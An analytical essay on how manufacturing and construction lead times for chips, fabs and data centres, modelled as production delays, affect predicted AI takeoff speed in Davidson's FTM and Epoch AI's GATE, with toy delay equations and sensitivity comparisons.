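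In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, according to SemiWiki, a chip-industry website. That makes three to five years from groundbreaking to full output. Wei was answering a question about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make his own chips, and Focus Taiwan reported that he also warned there is no shortcut. TSMC has an interest in discouraging its customers from building fabs, and Wei's estimate for construction is longer than the historical average. But *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture*, by Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, gives an even longer wait before production begins, at three to four years.

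TSMC's latest project looks faster. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reports that in October 2026 the company announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, though TSMC may have started preparing earlier. This pace is normal for Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives estimates from the engineering company Exyte that building a fab takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. If Wei's ramp-up times apply, the Tainan fab will reach full output between early 2029 and mid-2030.

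### Longer waits for larger projects

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis bases its lead times on what an AI company must do to get more computing power. A company that needs less than $30 million worth can rent existing chips almost immediately. Up to about $1 billion, it can buy chips and receive them in roughly half a year. A few billion dollars' worth of chips requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years. At about $30 billion, a chipmaker has to upgrade a fab substantially, which takes around two years, mostly because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines. At around $300 billion, upgrades may not be enough, in which case the industry has to build leading-edge fabs from scratch, for which Epoch AI allows four to five years, including permits.

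On these figures, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI also expected investors to wait to see whether one expansion pays off before funding the next, so longer projects would mean fewer rounds of investment per decade. If OpenAI's computing power had kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would have been worth a trillion dollars by about 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. It conceded that each tenfold increase might add much less to the lead time, perhaps four months.

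The rule describes a move from one kind of project to another. Lead times grow because a bigger buyer uses up the existing chips, then the existing data centres, then the spare capacity in existing fabs. The thresholds should therefore rise as the industry grows. Epoch AI compared a $300 billion order with TSMC's output in 2024, when it made one to two million H100s, and the industry has expanded quickly since. The rule doesn't imply that a large fab takes longer to build than a small one, and the construction data suggest otherwise. VerWey counted 56 fabs with a capacity of at least 100,000 silicon wafers a month, and their average construction times by region ranged from 655 to 731 days, about the same as for fabs in general.

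Chipmakers also don't seem to wait for one round of investment to pay off before starting the next. TSMC is building 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad at the same time, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026). An industry that builds fabs in parallel can grow quickly even if each one takes years, as long as companies order them early enough.

Neither takeoff model makes the lag longer for larger projects. In GATE, for example, doubling a huge compute stock in a year costs no more per chip than doubling a small one. Epoch AI acknowledges in its lead-time analysis that GATE does not represent these delays very explicitly.

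### From design code to a running data centre

For a single chip, Ning and colleagues add up the time as follows:

$$T = T_{\text{design}} + T_{\text{layout}} + \max\left(T_{\text{queue}} + \frac{N}{\mu} + L\right) + T_{\text{packaging}}$$

The terms are the time to design the chip, the time to turn the design into a finished layout, the time at the fab, and the time to test and package the result. At the fab, an order waits in a queue and then goes through production. *N* is the number of wafers ordered, μ is the number the fab can finish per month, and *L* is the time one batch takes to pass through every step. The formula takes the maximum because some products combine several pieces of silicon, and packaging can't begin until the last piece arrives.

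A batch of wafers takes about 12 weeks to make on older processes and 20 weeks at 5 nanometres, and testing and packaging take another six. Even with no queue, an advanced chip therefore takes half a year to produce once its design is finished. Order size can matter as much. Ning and colleagues estimate total 5-nanometre production at 97,000 wafers a month. An order for 100,000 wafers would add about a month if it used all of that capacity, and ten months if it used a tenth.

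Factories spend the first half-year making samples. *Defying Moore* allows 18 months from first design code to a working chip, including this half-year, which leaves about a year for design, layout and checking. Most of this work is checking, which can take up to 70% of a project's effort, according to SemiAnalysis. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, and each corrected version delays volume production by months.

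Epoch AI estimates that data centres above a gigawatt have lead times of one to three years. The developer Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts at its campus in Abilene, Texas, two years after construction began, whereas Meta's Hyperion site was due to take four to five years. A large new power plant adds two to three years if a site can't get electricity elsewhere.

The table sets these durations beside the parameters that represent them.

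| Stage | Measured duration | Source | Parameter in the FTM | Parameter in GATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design code to working samples | 18 months | *Defying Moore* | Hardware adoption delay (0, 1 or 2.5 years), at least in part | None |
| Volume production and packaging of a 5-nanometre chip | 6 months, plus queue and order size | Ning and colleagues | Hardware adoption delay | None |
| Substantial upgrade of a fab | 2 years | Epoch AI | Hardware adoption delay for a new process; 22% growth limit for more of the same chips | 2-year timescale |
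| New fab, construction to first production | 1.6–2.1 years (regional averages) | VerWey | As for an upgrade; 2.5-year setting comes closest | 2-year timescale |
| Ramp-up to full output | 1–2 years | SemiWiki | None | None |
| New leading-edge fab, including permits | 4–5 years | Epoch AI | Longer than any setting of the delay | At or above the top of the range (4 years) |
| Data centre | 1–2 years, or 1–3 above a gigawatt | Epoch AI | None | Covered only by the general cost of expansion |

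The construction data match GATE's two years less closely than they appear to, because they measure how long one fab takes to build, while GATE's timescale governs how fast the whole industry can grow before costs become serious. Capacity could more than double in two years if the industry can build twenty fabs as quickly as one, but growth could be much slower if toolmakers can equip only a few, even though each equipped fab would still take two years.

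### Adding up two cases

The total lag depends on which stages can overlap. For example, if a new chip design will use an existing production line, the design team needs 18 months to get working samples. Volume production can't safely begin before then and takes another six months, so the first large shipments arrive after two years. If the samples have a serious fault and the fab has to make a corrected version, the total rises to as much as two and a half years. The buyer can build an ordinary data centre during this time, so construction adds no delay unless it starts late.

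Whether this fits the FTM depends on when the delay starts. From the finished layout, the chip passes through the factories twice, once for samples and once in volume, which takes a year and matches Davidson's best guess. But starting from the layout treats the earlier design work as part of research, and the FTM counts a gain in FLOP per dollar as soon as the research input has produced it. If an idea counts as an improvement before anyone has written the design code, the delay should be two years.

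More steps can overlap when a chipmaker introduces a new process in a new fab. The chipmaker can order machines while builders put up the fab and designers work on chip layouts, but ramp-up can't start until the machines are in place. If toolmakers already sell the machines, reaching full output takes three to five years by Wei's figures, and the first useful chips could arrive one or two years before that. Permits would add to these times.

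If the process needs a machine that nobody makes yet, the toolmaker may hold up everything else. Suppose developing the machine and preparing to make it takes two years, which may well be optimistic. Delivery then takes 12 to 18 months, if the new machine is no slower to make than current ones. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, written by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States, implies another three or four months to set it up. With one to two years of ramp-up, the total is roughly four to six years. The fab building would be ready before the machine, so constructing it faster wouldn't help.

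These totals suggest that the FTM's best-guess delay is too short. Davidson's settings imply that about 40% of hardware progress needs a new fab. If those gains take four years and gains from new designs take one, the average delay is 2.2 years. If new designs take two years, the average is 2.8. Both averages are closer to his conservative setting of 2.5 years than to his best guess of one. A one-year delay is still defensible if almost all the gains during takeoff are expected to come from better designs made on existing production lines, and if the delay is measured from the finished layout.

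### The case for shorter lead times

All these durations come from a time when people did the work and demand for chips was large but not unlimited. Both could change during a takeoff. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy, the supply of chips will be the main limit on how many AI systems can run. Buyers would then pay a great deal to get chips sooner.

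xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the one to two years typical for its size. Fabs take longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan, partly for reasons that have little to do with physics. Tom's Hardware attributes the difference to slow permits and to American sites that don't operate around the clock. Epoch AI adds that developers could apply for permits before they have funding, and that a government-backed "AI Manhattan Project" could spend heavily to speed up construction.

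Chipmakers can also avoid waiting for a new building by converting existing capacity. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre capacity to 3-nanometre production, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). Car factories similarly switched to making aircraft engines and tanks in the Second World War. But munitions output grew by only 20–45% a year in the figures Davidson collected, doubling roughly every two to four years, even though governments could direct whole economies towards the task.

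AI labour would probably have its largest effect on chip design, where the work is already digital. Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, argues that development cycles could fall to a third of their present length. He reports that design problems that once took weeks to fix now often take days. His figure would shorten an 18-month cycle to six months, but a 5-nanometre sample spends that long at the fab and in packaging under normal conditions. AI would therefore have to reduce the design work to almost nothing, or engineers would have to get samples made faster. Chen expects some teams to move to smaller and cheaper test chips, which might help.

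Robots could work on construction sites and install equipment, and Epoch AI suggests that AI could improve the plans for such projects. It calls these possibilities very speculative and doubts that they would shorten lead times enough to prevent compute growth from slowing.

### The case that they would stay long

The Samsung engineer's *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* gives the most detailed argument that AI would change little. It estimates that if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, production of advanced chips would grow by about 17 or 18% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14%, even with capable humanoid robots. At that rate, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of a little over five.

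The engineer calls this estimate a guess from experience, but gives specific reasons for it. Machines for printing the smallest features take four to five months to assemble, and their parts come from specialised suppliers that also need time to expand. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. Engineers must run new equipment for weeks or months to find faults that only appear with use. Robots would add little inside a leading fab, where machines already do nearly everything except maintenance and repairs. More technicians would help, but people can train for entry-level jobs in 8 to 10 weeks, so there is no need to wait for robots.

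The supply of machines already looks tight. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Jeffrey Hou, a senior vice-president at TSMC, said in September 2026 that the company's forecast of its equipment needs had nearly doubled within six months. He described the supply chain as unprepared. Suppliers are struggling to keep up even though money and demand are plentiful. The revised forecast also shows how quickly chipmakers can raise their orders, so the shortage could ease in a few years as suppliers expand.

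Process yield, the share of chips that work, is harder to judge. Leading fabs have historically needed one to two years to raise it. A chip goes through thousands of manufacturing steps, and a change in one can cause a defect hundreds of steps later. Engineers have to make real wafers, find the faults, adjust the process and try again. If a full run takes 20 weeks, they can complete only about three to five consecutive runs in one to two years. In practice, they start new batches before old ones finish and learn from partial results.

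Most of this time is spent waiting for wafers, so faster analysis would save little of it. AI would help much more if it could learn enough from each run to need fewer of them. An AI that found the right settings in two runs instead of four would save 40 weeks. The engineer doubts that simulation could replace physical runs, because factories discover some kinds of defect only at high volume. That is a good reason to expect some runs to remain necessary, but we can't infer from it how many a much better engineer would need.

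AI could plausibly remove most of the year that people spend designing and checking a chip. High demand could shorten construction, especially in countries where it is slow. The time wafers spend in the fab and the time toolmakers need to expand look much harder to cut by a large factor within a few years.

### A constant lag in both models

Neither model lets AI shorten the lag itself, because the FTM's hardware adoption delay and the settings of GATE's adjustment cost stay constant throughout a simulation. A GATE user can represent a breakthrough in chip manufacturing by choosing milder settings, but those settings apply from the first year, before AI could have caused the breakthrough.

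On its own, this omission makes predicted takeoffs too slow. The error grows towards the end of a takeoff, when AI would be best at removing delays and hardware research would be fastest. Setting the initial lag too short makes predicted takeoffs too fast, and in the FTM this error is probably larger. Suppose AI eliminated all human design time and halved the four years needed for a new process in a new fab. New designs would still take a year in the factories. With the same 40% share for new fabs, the average lag would fall from 2.8 years to 1.4, which is still longer than the one year the FTM assumes from the start.

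With the conservative lag setting of 2.5 years, the FTM would be roughly right at first and too slow later. In GATE, hardware gains begin too early because the planner can buy the latest design immediately. But if AI made factories easier to build, GATE would increasingly underestimate how fast the compute stock could grow.

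## What a delay does to self-reinforcing growth

A lag of one to three years can have little effect on a takeoff or be the main limit on it, depending on how fast the feedback loop would run without the lag. The FTM and GATE are too complex to show this clearly, so the equations below illustrate it more simply. They come from neither model and use round numbers instead of estimates.

### One loop

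Let *x* be something that feeds back on itself, such as the stock of computing power. Suppose that its growth today depends on its level one delay ago:

$$x'(t) = a\,x(t-d)$$

Here *d* is the delay in years and *a* is the strength of the feedback. Without a delay, *x* grows exponentially at the rate *a*. With a delay it still settles into exponential growth, but at a lower rate *g*. Substituting *x* = *e*<sup>*gt*</sup> into both sides and cancelling the common factor gives:

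$$g = a\,e^{-gd}$$

The factor *e*<sup>−*gd*</sup> is the size of *x* one delay ago divided by its current size. This ratio is smaller when *x* grows faster, so a delay reduces growth more in a fast loop than in a slow one.

A given delay slows a fast loop proportionally more than a slow one. A one-year delay leaves a loop with *a* = 0.3 per year with 79% of its growth rate, but a loop with *a* = 3 per year with only 35%. Without a delay, the slow loop doubles every 2.3 years. A one-year delay lowers its growth rate from 0.30 to 0.24 per year and raises its doubling time to 2.9 years, while a 2.5-year delay lowers the rate to 0.19 and raises the doubling time to 3.7 years. The fast loop doubles every 2.8 months without a delay. Its growth rate falls from 3 to 1.05 per year with a one-year delay, which raises its doubling time to 8 months, and to 0.63 with a 2.5-year delay, which raises it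 to 13 months.

The proportion of the growth rate lost to a delay depends only on *a* times *d*. A delay halves the growth rate when it is twice as long as the loop's undelayed doubling time. That is six years for a loop that would otherwise double every three years, and six months for one that would otherwise double every three months.

Stronger feedback can't easily make up for the delay. The fast loop would need an *a* of 60, twenty times as much feedback, to grow at a rate of 3 with a one-year delay. The delay also brings some forecasts closer together. Two forecasters who put *a* at 3 and 30 would predict growth rates that differ tenfold without a delay, but rates of 1.05 and 2.5 with a one-year delay. The delay therefore makes the forecast less sensitive to how good AI becomes at designing chips.

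### Why a fixed delay rules out infinite growth

Some models without a delay predict that growth becomes infinite on a specific date. The simplest is *x*′ = *x*<sup>2</sup>. If *x* starts at 1 and time is in years, the solution is 1/(1 − *t*), which reaches infinity after one year.

There is a general test for equations in which the growth of *x* is a positive function *F* of its current level. The time needed to pass through each small step d*x* is d*x*/*F*(*x*), so the time to reach infinity is:

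$$T = \int_{x_0}^{\infty}\frac{dx}{F(x)}$$

The date is finite if this integral is finite, as Ichida (2026) sets out in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*. For a power of *x*, the integral is finite if the exponent is greater than one. The research law in the FTM and GATE meets this condition if AI does all the software research and the returns are greater than one, until software efficiency nears the ceilings that both models impose.

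With a fixed delay of one year, the equation becomes *x*′(*t*) = *x*(*t* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. Each year's growth then depends only on the previous year's values. If *x* was 1 throughout the year before the start, it reaches 2 after one year, 4.3 after two, 13 after three and 78 after four. Growth keeps speeding up, but each year adds a finite amount, so *x* is finite at every future date. The same argument works for every fixed delay and for much steeper rules than a square.

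The delay affects a forecast even if growth never becomes infinite. The rise from 13 to 78 takes about 23 days in the undelayed equation and a year with the delay.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches the same conclusion for feedback that advances in separate rounds. Infinite growth in a finite time would require infinitely many rounds in that time, so the rounds would have to shorten toward zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite. Rounds that start at one year and halve each time add up to two years, but rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shorten too slowly to have a finite total. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time for a round can approach zero. The feedback loops that could improve AI take from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to today's chip-printing machines. The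 shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research.

Ord also describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, with speed becoming infinite after four years. But if producing a new generation of chips takes at least a year however fast the researchers think, computers are only eight times as fast after four years as at the start.

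The result depends on a hard minimum wait. Ichida (2026), in *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations*, studied growth that depends on an average of all past values, weighted toward the most recent. If growth follows this average raised to any power above one, the growing quantity still becomes infinite in finite time, however slowly the weights fade, because a small part of the response arrives immediately.

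Ichida's fading average follows the same kind of equation as a stock of chips that wear out at a constant rate. Slow turnover of installed chips can therefore postpone infinite growth but not prevent it, whereas a fixed delay in hardware adoption can prevent it if all the feedback is subject to the delay.

The year-by-year argument depends on that last condition, so it doesn't cover systems in which part of the growth still responds to the present state. *Delay-induced blow-up in a planar oscillation model* (2018) presents one such case, an oscillating system that reaches infinity only because of a constant delay. The argument also doesn't cover takeoff models with a fast software loop, because a better algorithm can be used without waiting for new chips.

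### Fast software and slow hardware

Let *C* be effective compute relative to its starting level. Suppose software efficiency follows current effective compute to the power *s*, and hardware follows the effective compute of one delay ago to the power *h*. Effective compute is the product of the two:

$$C(t) = C(t)^{s}\;C(t-d)^{h}$$

If *s* is below one, collecting the present values on the left and taking logarithms gives:

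$$\log C(t) = \frac{h}{1-s}\,\log C(t-d)$$

The software loop amplifies gains from the hardware loop. A tenfold gain in hardware raises effective compute tenfold. This improves software, which raises effective compute again by a smaller factor, and so on. With *s* = 0.6, effective compute ends up about 300 times higher.

If *h* is 0.8, the logarithm of effective compute then doubles once per delay. Effective compute takes two delays to grow from one order of magnitude above its starting level to four orders above it, which is 2 years if *d* is 1 and 5 years if *d* is 2.5. The table shows how this changes with *s* while *h* stays at 0.8.

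| Software exponent *s* | Factor by which log *C* grows per delay | Years from 1 to 4 orders of magnitude, 1-year delay | Same, 2.5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

In every row, the time is proportional to the hardware production delay, and software determines how many of those delays the rise takes. If *s* and *h* add up to less than one, each round brings a smaller gain than the last and the feedback fades out.

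The hardware lag therefore determines how fast growth accelerates when software can't keep accelerating by itself but software and hardware together can. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of being able to sustain acceleration alone, compared with about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. On those figures, there is about a 50% chance that a lasting acceleration would have to wait for chips.

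When *s* is one or more, the equation has no sensible solution, because software would improve without limit in an instant. In practice, the time that software research takes then limits how fast software improves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that such a loop could produce far more advanced AI within months, even with fixed computing power.

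Hardware could still help if the software loop started slowly. Suppose chips are fixed, AI does all the software research, and the returns to that research are 1.25, as Davidson assumed. If software efficiency is growing tenfold a year at the start, it takes 1.8 years to rise by a factor of 10,000, which is Davidson's best guess for how much effective compute grows during a takeoff. With a one-year lag, chips designed at the start would arrive a little over halfway through and shorten the rest. If automation made software research five times faster from the outset, the same rise would take about four and a half months, and no chip designed during it would arrive in time.

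In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. A fixed delay in just the other sectors would rule out infinite growth only if software could not reach it without their contribution.

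### What the small models leave out

The two-loop model makes the production delay look more important than it is because it leaves out the time research takes. If each round also needed a year of design work, increasing the production delay from 1 to 2.5 years would lengthen the round from 2 to 3.5 years. Takeoff would then take 1.75 times as long, rather than 2.5 times.

People would also keep improving and buying hardware without AI's help. If this adds 0.3 a year to growth, independent of the delayed feedback, the fast loop's growth rate rises from 1.05 to 1.2 a year with a one-year delay, and from 0.63 to 0.75 with a 2.5-year delay. In both cases, the loop still grows less than half as fast as it would without the delay.

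None of the equations includes a limit on efficiency or a point at which easy gains run out. Real feedback loops would slow down as they approached such limits, perhaps before reaching the rates at which a delay would reduce growth most.

The delay in these models is also constant. If it started at one year and AI halved it in every round, infinitely many rounds would fit within two years. But an advanced chip spends half a year in production and packaging, so the delay could not fall below that unless AI changed the manufacturing itself.

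Investors' foresight is missing too. It helps more with the number of chips than with their quality, because investors can order factories years ahead, but better chips have to be designed first.

### Time to build in economics

Economists have studied production lags for much longer, under the name "time to build". In *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, Kydland and Prescott (1982) presented a model of business cycles in which it is crucial that new capital takes several periods to construct, and fitted the model to quarterly data on the post-war American economy. They argued that models in which capital takes one period to produce were inadequate, even with adjustment costs. But they wanted to explain fluctuations, and a delay that matters over a few quarters might have little effect on long-run growth.

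Later work added the delay to growth models. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) reviews one in which output is proportional to the capital stock one delay earlier. If people save a constant share of output and capital never wears out, this model is the same as the single loop above, with *a* equal to the saving rate times output per unit of capital.

In *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, Bambi (2008) proved that the full model, in which people choose how much to save, has a unique path of steady growth and that the economy oscillates as it approaches this path. The fast loop behaves similarly. With a one-year delay and a constant past, *x* grows by factors of 4, 2.88, 2.83 and 2.86 in its first four years. The oscillations fade so quickly here that the steady factor of 2.86 approximates growth well from the second year on.

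*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) is a more direct precedent for takeoff models. It tested whether investment delays would prevent AI from greatly accelerating economic growth. In its equations, actual investment moves gradually towards what people save, so the lag is spread out, as in Ichida's fading average. If the average lag is 1/*a*, growth falls to 62% of its undelayed rate, compared with 57% for a fixed delay of the same length. The paper concludes that the effect is safe to ignore because other parts of the calculation are much more uncertain. That is reasonable for an economy growing by tens of per cent a year. The effect is harder to ignore in the fast loop, where an average lag of 2.5 years would reduce growth from 3 to 0.91.

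Both approaches treat the length of the lag as given. Fernandes and Rigato (2025) found in *K Wasn't Built in a Day* that firms partly choose it. In their data on large construction projects in India, the median project took 2.5 years and the average one 3.5. When a banking shock reduced the supply of credit, the more exposed firms started fewer new projects but finished existing ones faster. Fernandes and Rigato explain this with a model in which firms can speed up a project at a steadily rising cost. They cite the Pentagon, whose builders worked around the clock during the Second World War and spent $63 million against a budget of $35 million. A takeoff model built this way would include a delay, which GATE lacks, and would let firms pay to shorten it, which the FTM does not allow.

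### How an adjustment cost differs from a delay

The cost equation in *GATE* contains only current values, so a modeller can calculate today's expansion from today's stock, spending and FLOP per dollar. A delay equation also requires the whole history of the last *d* years, because chips already on their way will arrive regardless of what anyone decides now.

Lucca (2007), in *Resuscitating Time-to-Build*, showed that time-to-build delays and adjustment costs can nonetheless be equivalent. If firms invest in many interdependent projects of uncertain duration, investment responds to small shocks as if firms faced an adjustment cost. This gives GATE only limited support, because the equivalence is approximate and holds only for small shocks, and a takeoff would be a large one. Lucca's cost also depends on how much investment changes, while GATE's depends on investment relative to the existing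 stock.

Suppose that, in the single loop without depreciation, spending at the base price would make the compute stock grow at the rate *a*. With GATE's default costs, the actual growth rate *r* satisfies (1 + 2*r*)<sup>4</sup> = 1 + 8*a*. The table compares *r* with the growth rates under a fixed delay and a spread-out lag.

| Growth rate without any friction | Fixed delay of 2.5 years | Spread-out lag averaging 2.5 years | GATE's default adjustment cost |
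|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 10.8 | 3.0 |

In the first two rows, GATE's adjustment cost slows the loop almost exactly as much as a 2.5-year delay, Davidson's conservative setting. This match is a coincidence of the default values. For the arrival of a single better chip, the effect of the adjustment cost was more like that of a one-year delay. In faster loops, the adjustment cost slows growth less than the 2.5-year delay does, because growth rises roughly with the fourth root of *a* under the adjustment cost but only with the logarithm of *a* under a fixed delay.

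An adjustment cost like GATE's default delays infinite growth but does not prevent it. Suppose that, without the cost, the growth rate rises in proportion to some power of the stock. GATE's default cost divides that power by four once growth is fast. The growth rate still rises as a power of the stock, so the stock would still reach infinity in a finite time. In GATE, limits on efficiency and heat keep growth finite.

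## How far predicted takeoff speeds move when the lag changes

The single-loop equations suggest that a delay of one to three years could be the main limit on takeoff. In the FTM, the hardware adoption delay appears to matter much less. Davidson doesn't list it among the seven parameters that most affect takeoff speed, and rough calculations suggest that raising it from one year to 2.5 years would usually add a few months. The effect could be much larger if software progress failed to speed up. There appears to be no published test of the lag in GATE.

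### What the FTM predicts

With every parameter at Davidson's best guess, takeoff lasts about five years. The median of his 10,000 simulations is shorter, at 2.9 years, for two reasons. First, he rejected combinations of assumptions under which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This removed many of the largest distances between the two milestones and cut the median distance from a factor of 10,000 to about 2,000. Second, the simulations allow for the possibility that research is much easier to automate than other work.

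The table gives the length of takeoff in years. The second row shows the same simulations with a lower estimate of the compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, about 10<sup>31</sup> operations with 2020 algorithms instead of 10<sup>36</sup>. The third row gives Davidson's own beliefs after he adjusted for the model's limitations.

| | 10th percentile | 20th | Median | 80th | 90th |
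|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulations | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| Lower training requirement | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own view | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 20 |

Davidson thinks he probably overstated how strongly the parameters move together, which would make the extreme results too extreme.

The main simulations in the 2023 report had a median date of 2043 for full automation, and the version with the lower training requirement had a median of 2033. More recent forecasts from the AI Futures Project and METR, for 2027 and 2032, concern AI research rather than all cognitive tasks, but they suggest that the report's main estimate was much too late. An error in the date doesn't by itself mean that the predicted length of takeoff was wrong.

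### Seven parameters that matter more

Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the public code for the simulation, includes the test behind the ranking. It moves one parameter at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value, holds the others at their best guesses, and orders the parameters by how much the length of takeoff changes. Davidson concluded that these matter most, in this order:

1. The compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task.
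2. The distance in effective compute between that AI and AI that can do 20% of tasks.
3. The crowding penalty in research.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is to automate chip and software research than other work.
6. How severely the research tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest.
7. How far developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer.

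The hardware adoption delay, the returns to hardware research and the growth rate of chip production are all missing. Hardware generally seems to affect the FTM's takeoff speed less than software does.

The third parameter, crowding, does affect one kind of hardware lag. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that FLOP per dollar responds slowly when research spending grows faster, and that crowding makes this response take longer. The adoption delay alone therefore doesn't show how much all hardware lags matter.

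Davidson's summary ranks the parameters but gives no number of years for the delay. That number is easy to get from the code, because one command compares the results at a parameter's three settings.

Such a ranking depends on the width of each parameter's range as well as on the model. The second parameter runs from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100,000,000, while the delay runs only from zero to 2.5 years. The delay might rank higher if its range included the longest measured lead times, though probably only in slow takeoffs, since lengthening a delay that already outlasts the takeoff has little further effect.

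### Progress that doesn't wait for new chips

Some of the growth in effective compute doesn't depend on new chip designs. After wake-up, the FTM lets the largest training run's share of the world's chips roughly triple each year until it reaches a cap. Davidson calculates that human investment alone could increase effective compute a hundredfold in two or three years, with a tenfold increase coming from using a larger share of existing chips. He attributes most of the simulated takeoffs that last less than a year either to this reallocation, when takeoff requires only a small increase in effective compute, or to AI having already automated much of AI research when takeoff begins.

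Software can do the same over longer distances. A small model with round numbers, separate from the FTM, shows how much. Suppose effective compute *C* starts at 1 and must reach 10,000. Software research and hardware research each contribute 0.2 orders of magnitude a year at first, and spending contributes another 0.1. Together they match the half an order of magnitude a year in Davidson's own rough calculation of takeoff without AI's help. AI then speeds up both kinds of research in proportion to the fourth root of *C*, so each is ten times faster by the end. Hardware gains arrive after a delay of *d* years:

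$$\frac{d}{dt}\log_{10} C(t) = 0.1 + 0.2\,C(t)^{1/4} + 0.2\,C(t-d)^{1/4}$$

Before takeoff begins, *C* is set to 1, meaning AI hasn't sped anything up yet. The middle row of the table uses this equation to give the length of takeoff in years. The other rows change how much AI speeds up software research. In the last column, the delay is so long that AI's contribution to hardware never arrives.

| Speed-up of software research by the end | No delay | 1 year | 2.5 years | Endless delay |
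|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Tenfold | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Hundredfold | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

In the middle row, lengthening the delay from one year to 2.5 years adds about four months. Even an endless delay adds only five months to the one-year case, because software progress completes the takeoff before faster chip research would have helped much. This seems the most likely explanation for the delay's low ranking. For comparison, lowering the training requirement in Davidson's simulations shortened the median takeoff by more than a year.

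In the top row, by contrast, software research never speeds up, so a delay of 2.5 years adds two years to takeoff, and further delay keeps lengthening it. All the acceleration has to come from hardware, much as in the two-loop model when software can't accelerate by itself.

### What a one-at-a-time test misses

The FTM's test varies the delay while holding software at its best guess, which is comparable to a single row of the table. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review that Davidson published alongside his report, made this objection to the test in general. Testing one parameter with the others at their default values can be misleading if its effect depends on those values. The reviewer suggested averaging each parameter's effect over many values of the others and measuring how pairs of parameters interact. The reviewer also suggested calculating how strongly each parameter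 correlates with takeoff speed across the 10,000 simulations.

The most useful parameter to vary together with the hardware delay would be the returns to software research. Results from the small model suggest that the delay could have little effect on average and still determine how long the slowest takeoffs last. Epoch AI itself describes the published sensitivity analysis as "superficial".

The reviewer also proposed starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicts the next ten years. That would be a good test of other parts of the FTM but would reveal little about the delay, because FLOP per dollar grew fairly steadily over that period. Under steady growth, a model with a longer delay and better unreleased designs predicts the same chips on sale as one with a shorter delay, and their predictions differ only when research accelerates.

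Another possible reason for the low ranking is that a delay postpones the start of takeoff as well as the end, so part of its effect cancels out. AI helps with chip research before it can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, and a longer delay makes this early help arrive later too. If takeoff in the middle row of the table is measured only from the point when effective compute has grown tenfold, a one-year delay postpones the start by a little under two months and the end by about seven. The cancellation is fairly small because AI speeds up research much less at the start than at the end.

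### The last two years before full automation

Davidson's simulations give some reason to think the delay matters. This table gives the median doubling times, in years, as full automation approaches. Davidson calculated each median separately, so the numbers in a column don't come from a single simulation.

| Years before full automation | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
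| Software efficiency | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

If FLOP per dollar kept improving at its final pace, a 2.5-year delay would hold back a more than 300-fold improvement, compared with tenfold for a one-year delay. On those figures, the choice of delay looks very important.

But hardware research reaches this pace only near full automation, and the chips on sale depend on earlier research. Interpolating the growth rates between the published points gives a more realistic comparison. Designs improve about twofold between 3.5 and two years before full automation, then about 3.5-fold over the next year. One year before full automation, chips on sale after a 2.5-year delay would therefore be about half as good as those on sale after a one-year delay.

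The difference is larger by the time of full automation, when the chips on sale under the two delays would differ by a factor of about 4.6. That is still only about a fifth of the median takeoff distance, measured in orders of magnitude. If software efficiency doubled every 0.2 years, it could make up the shortfall in about five months.

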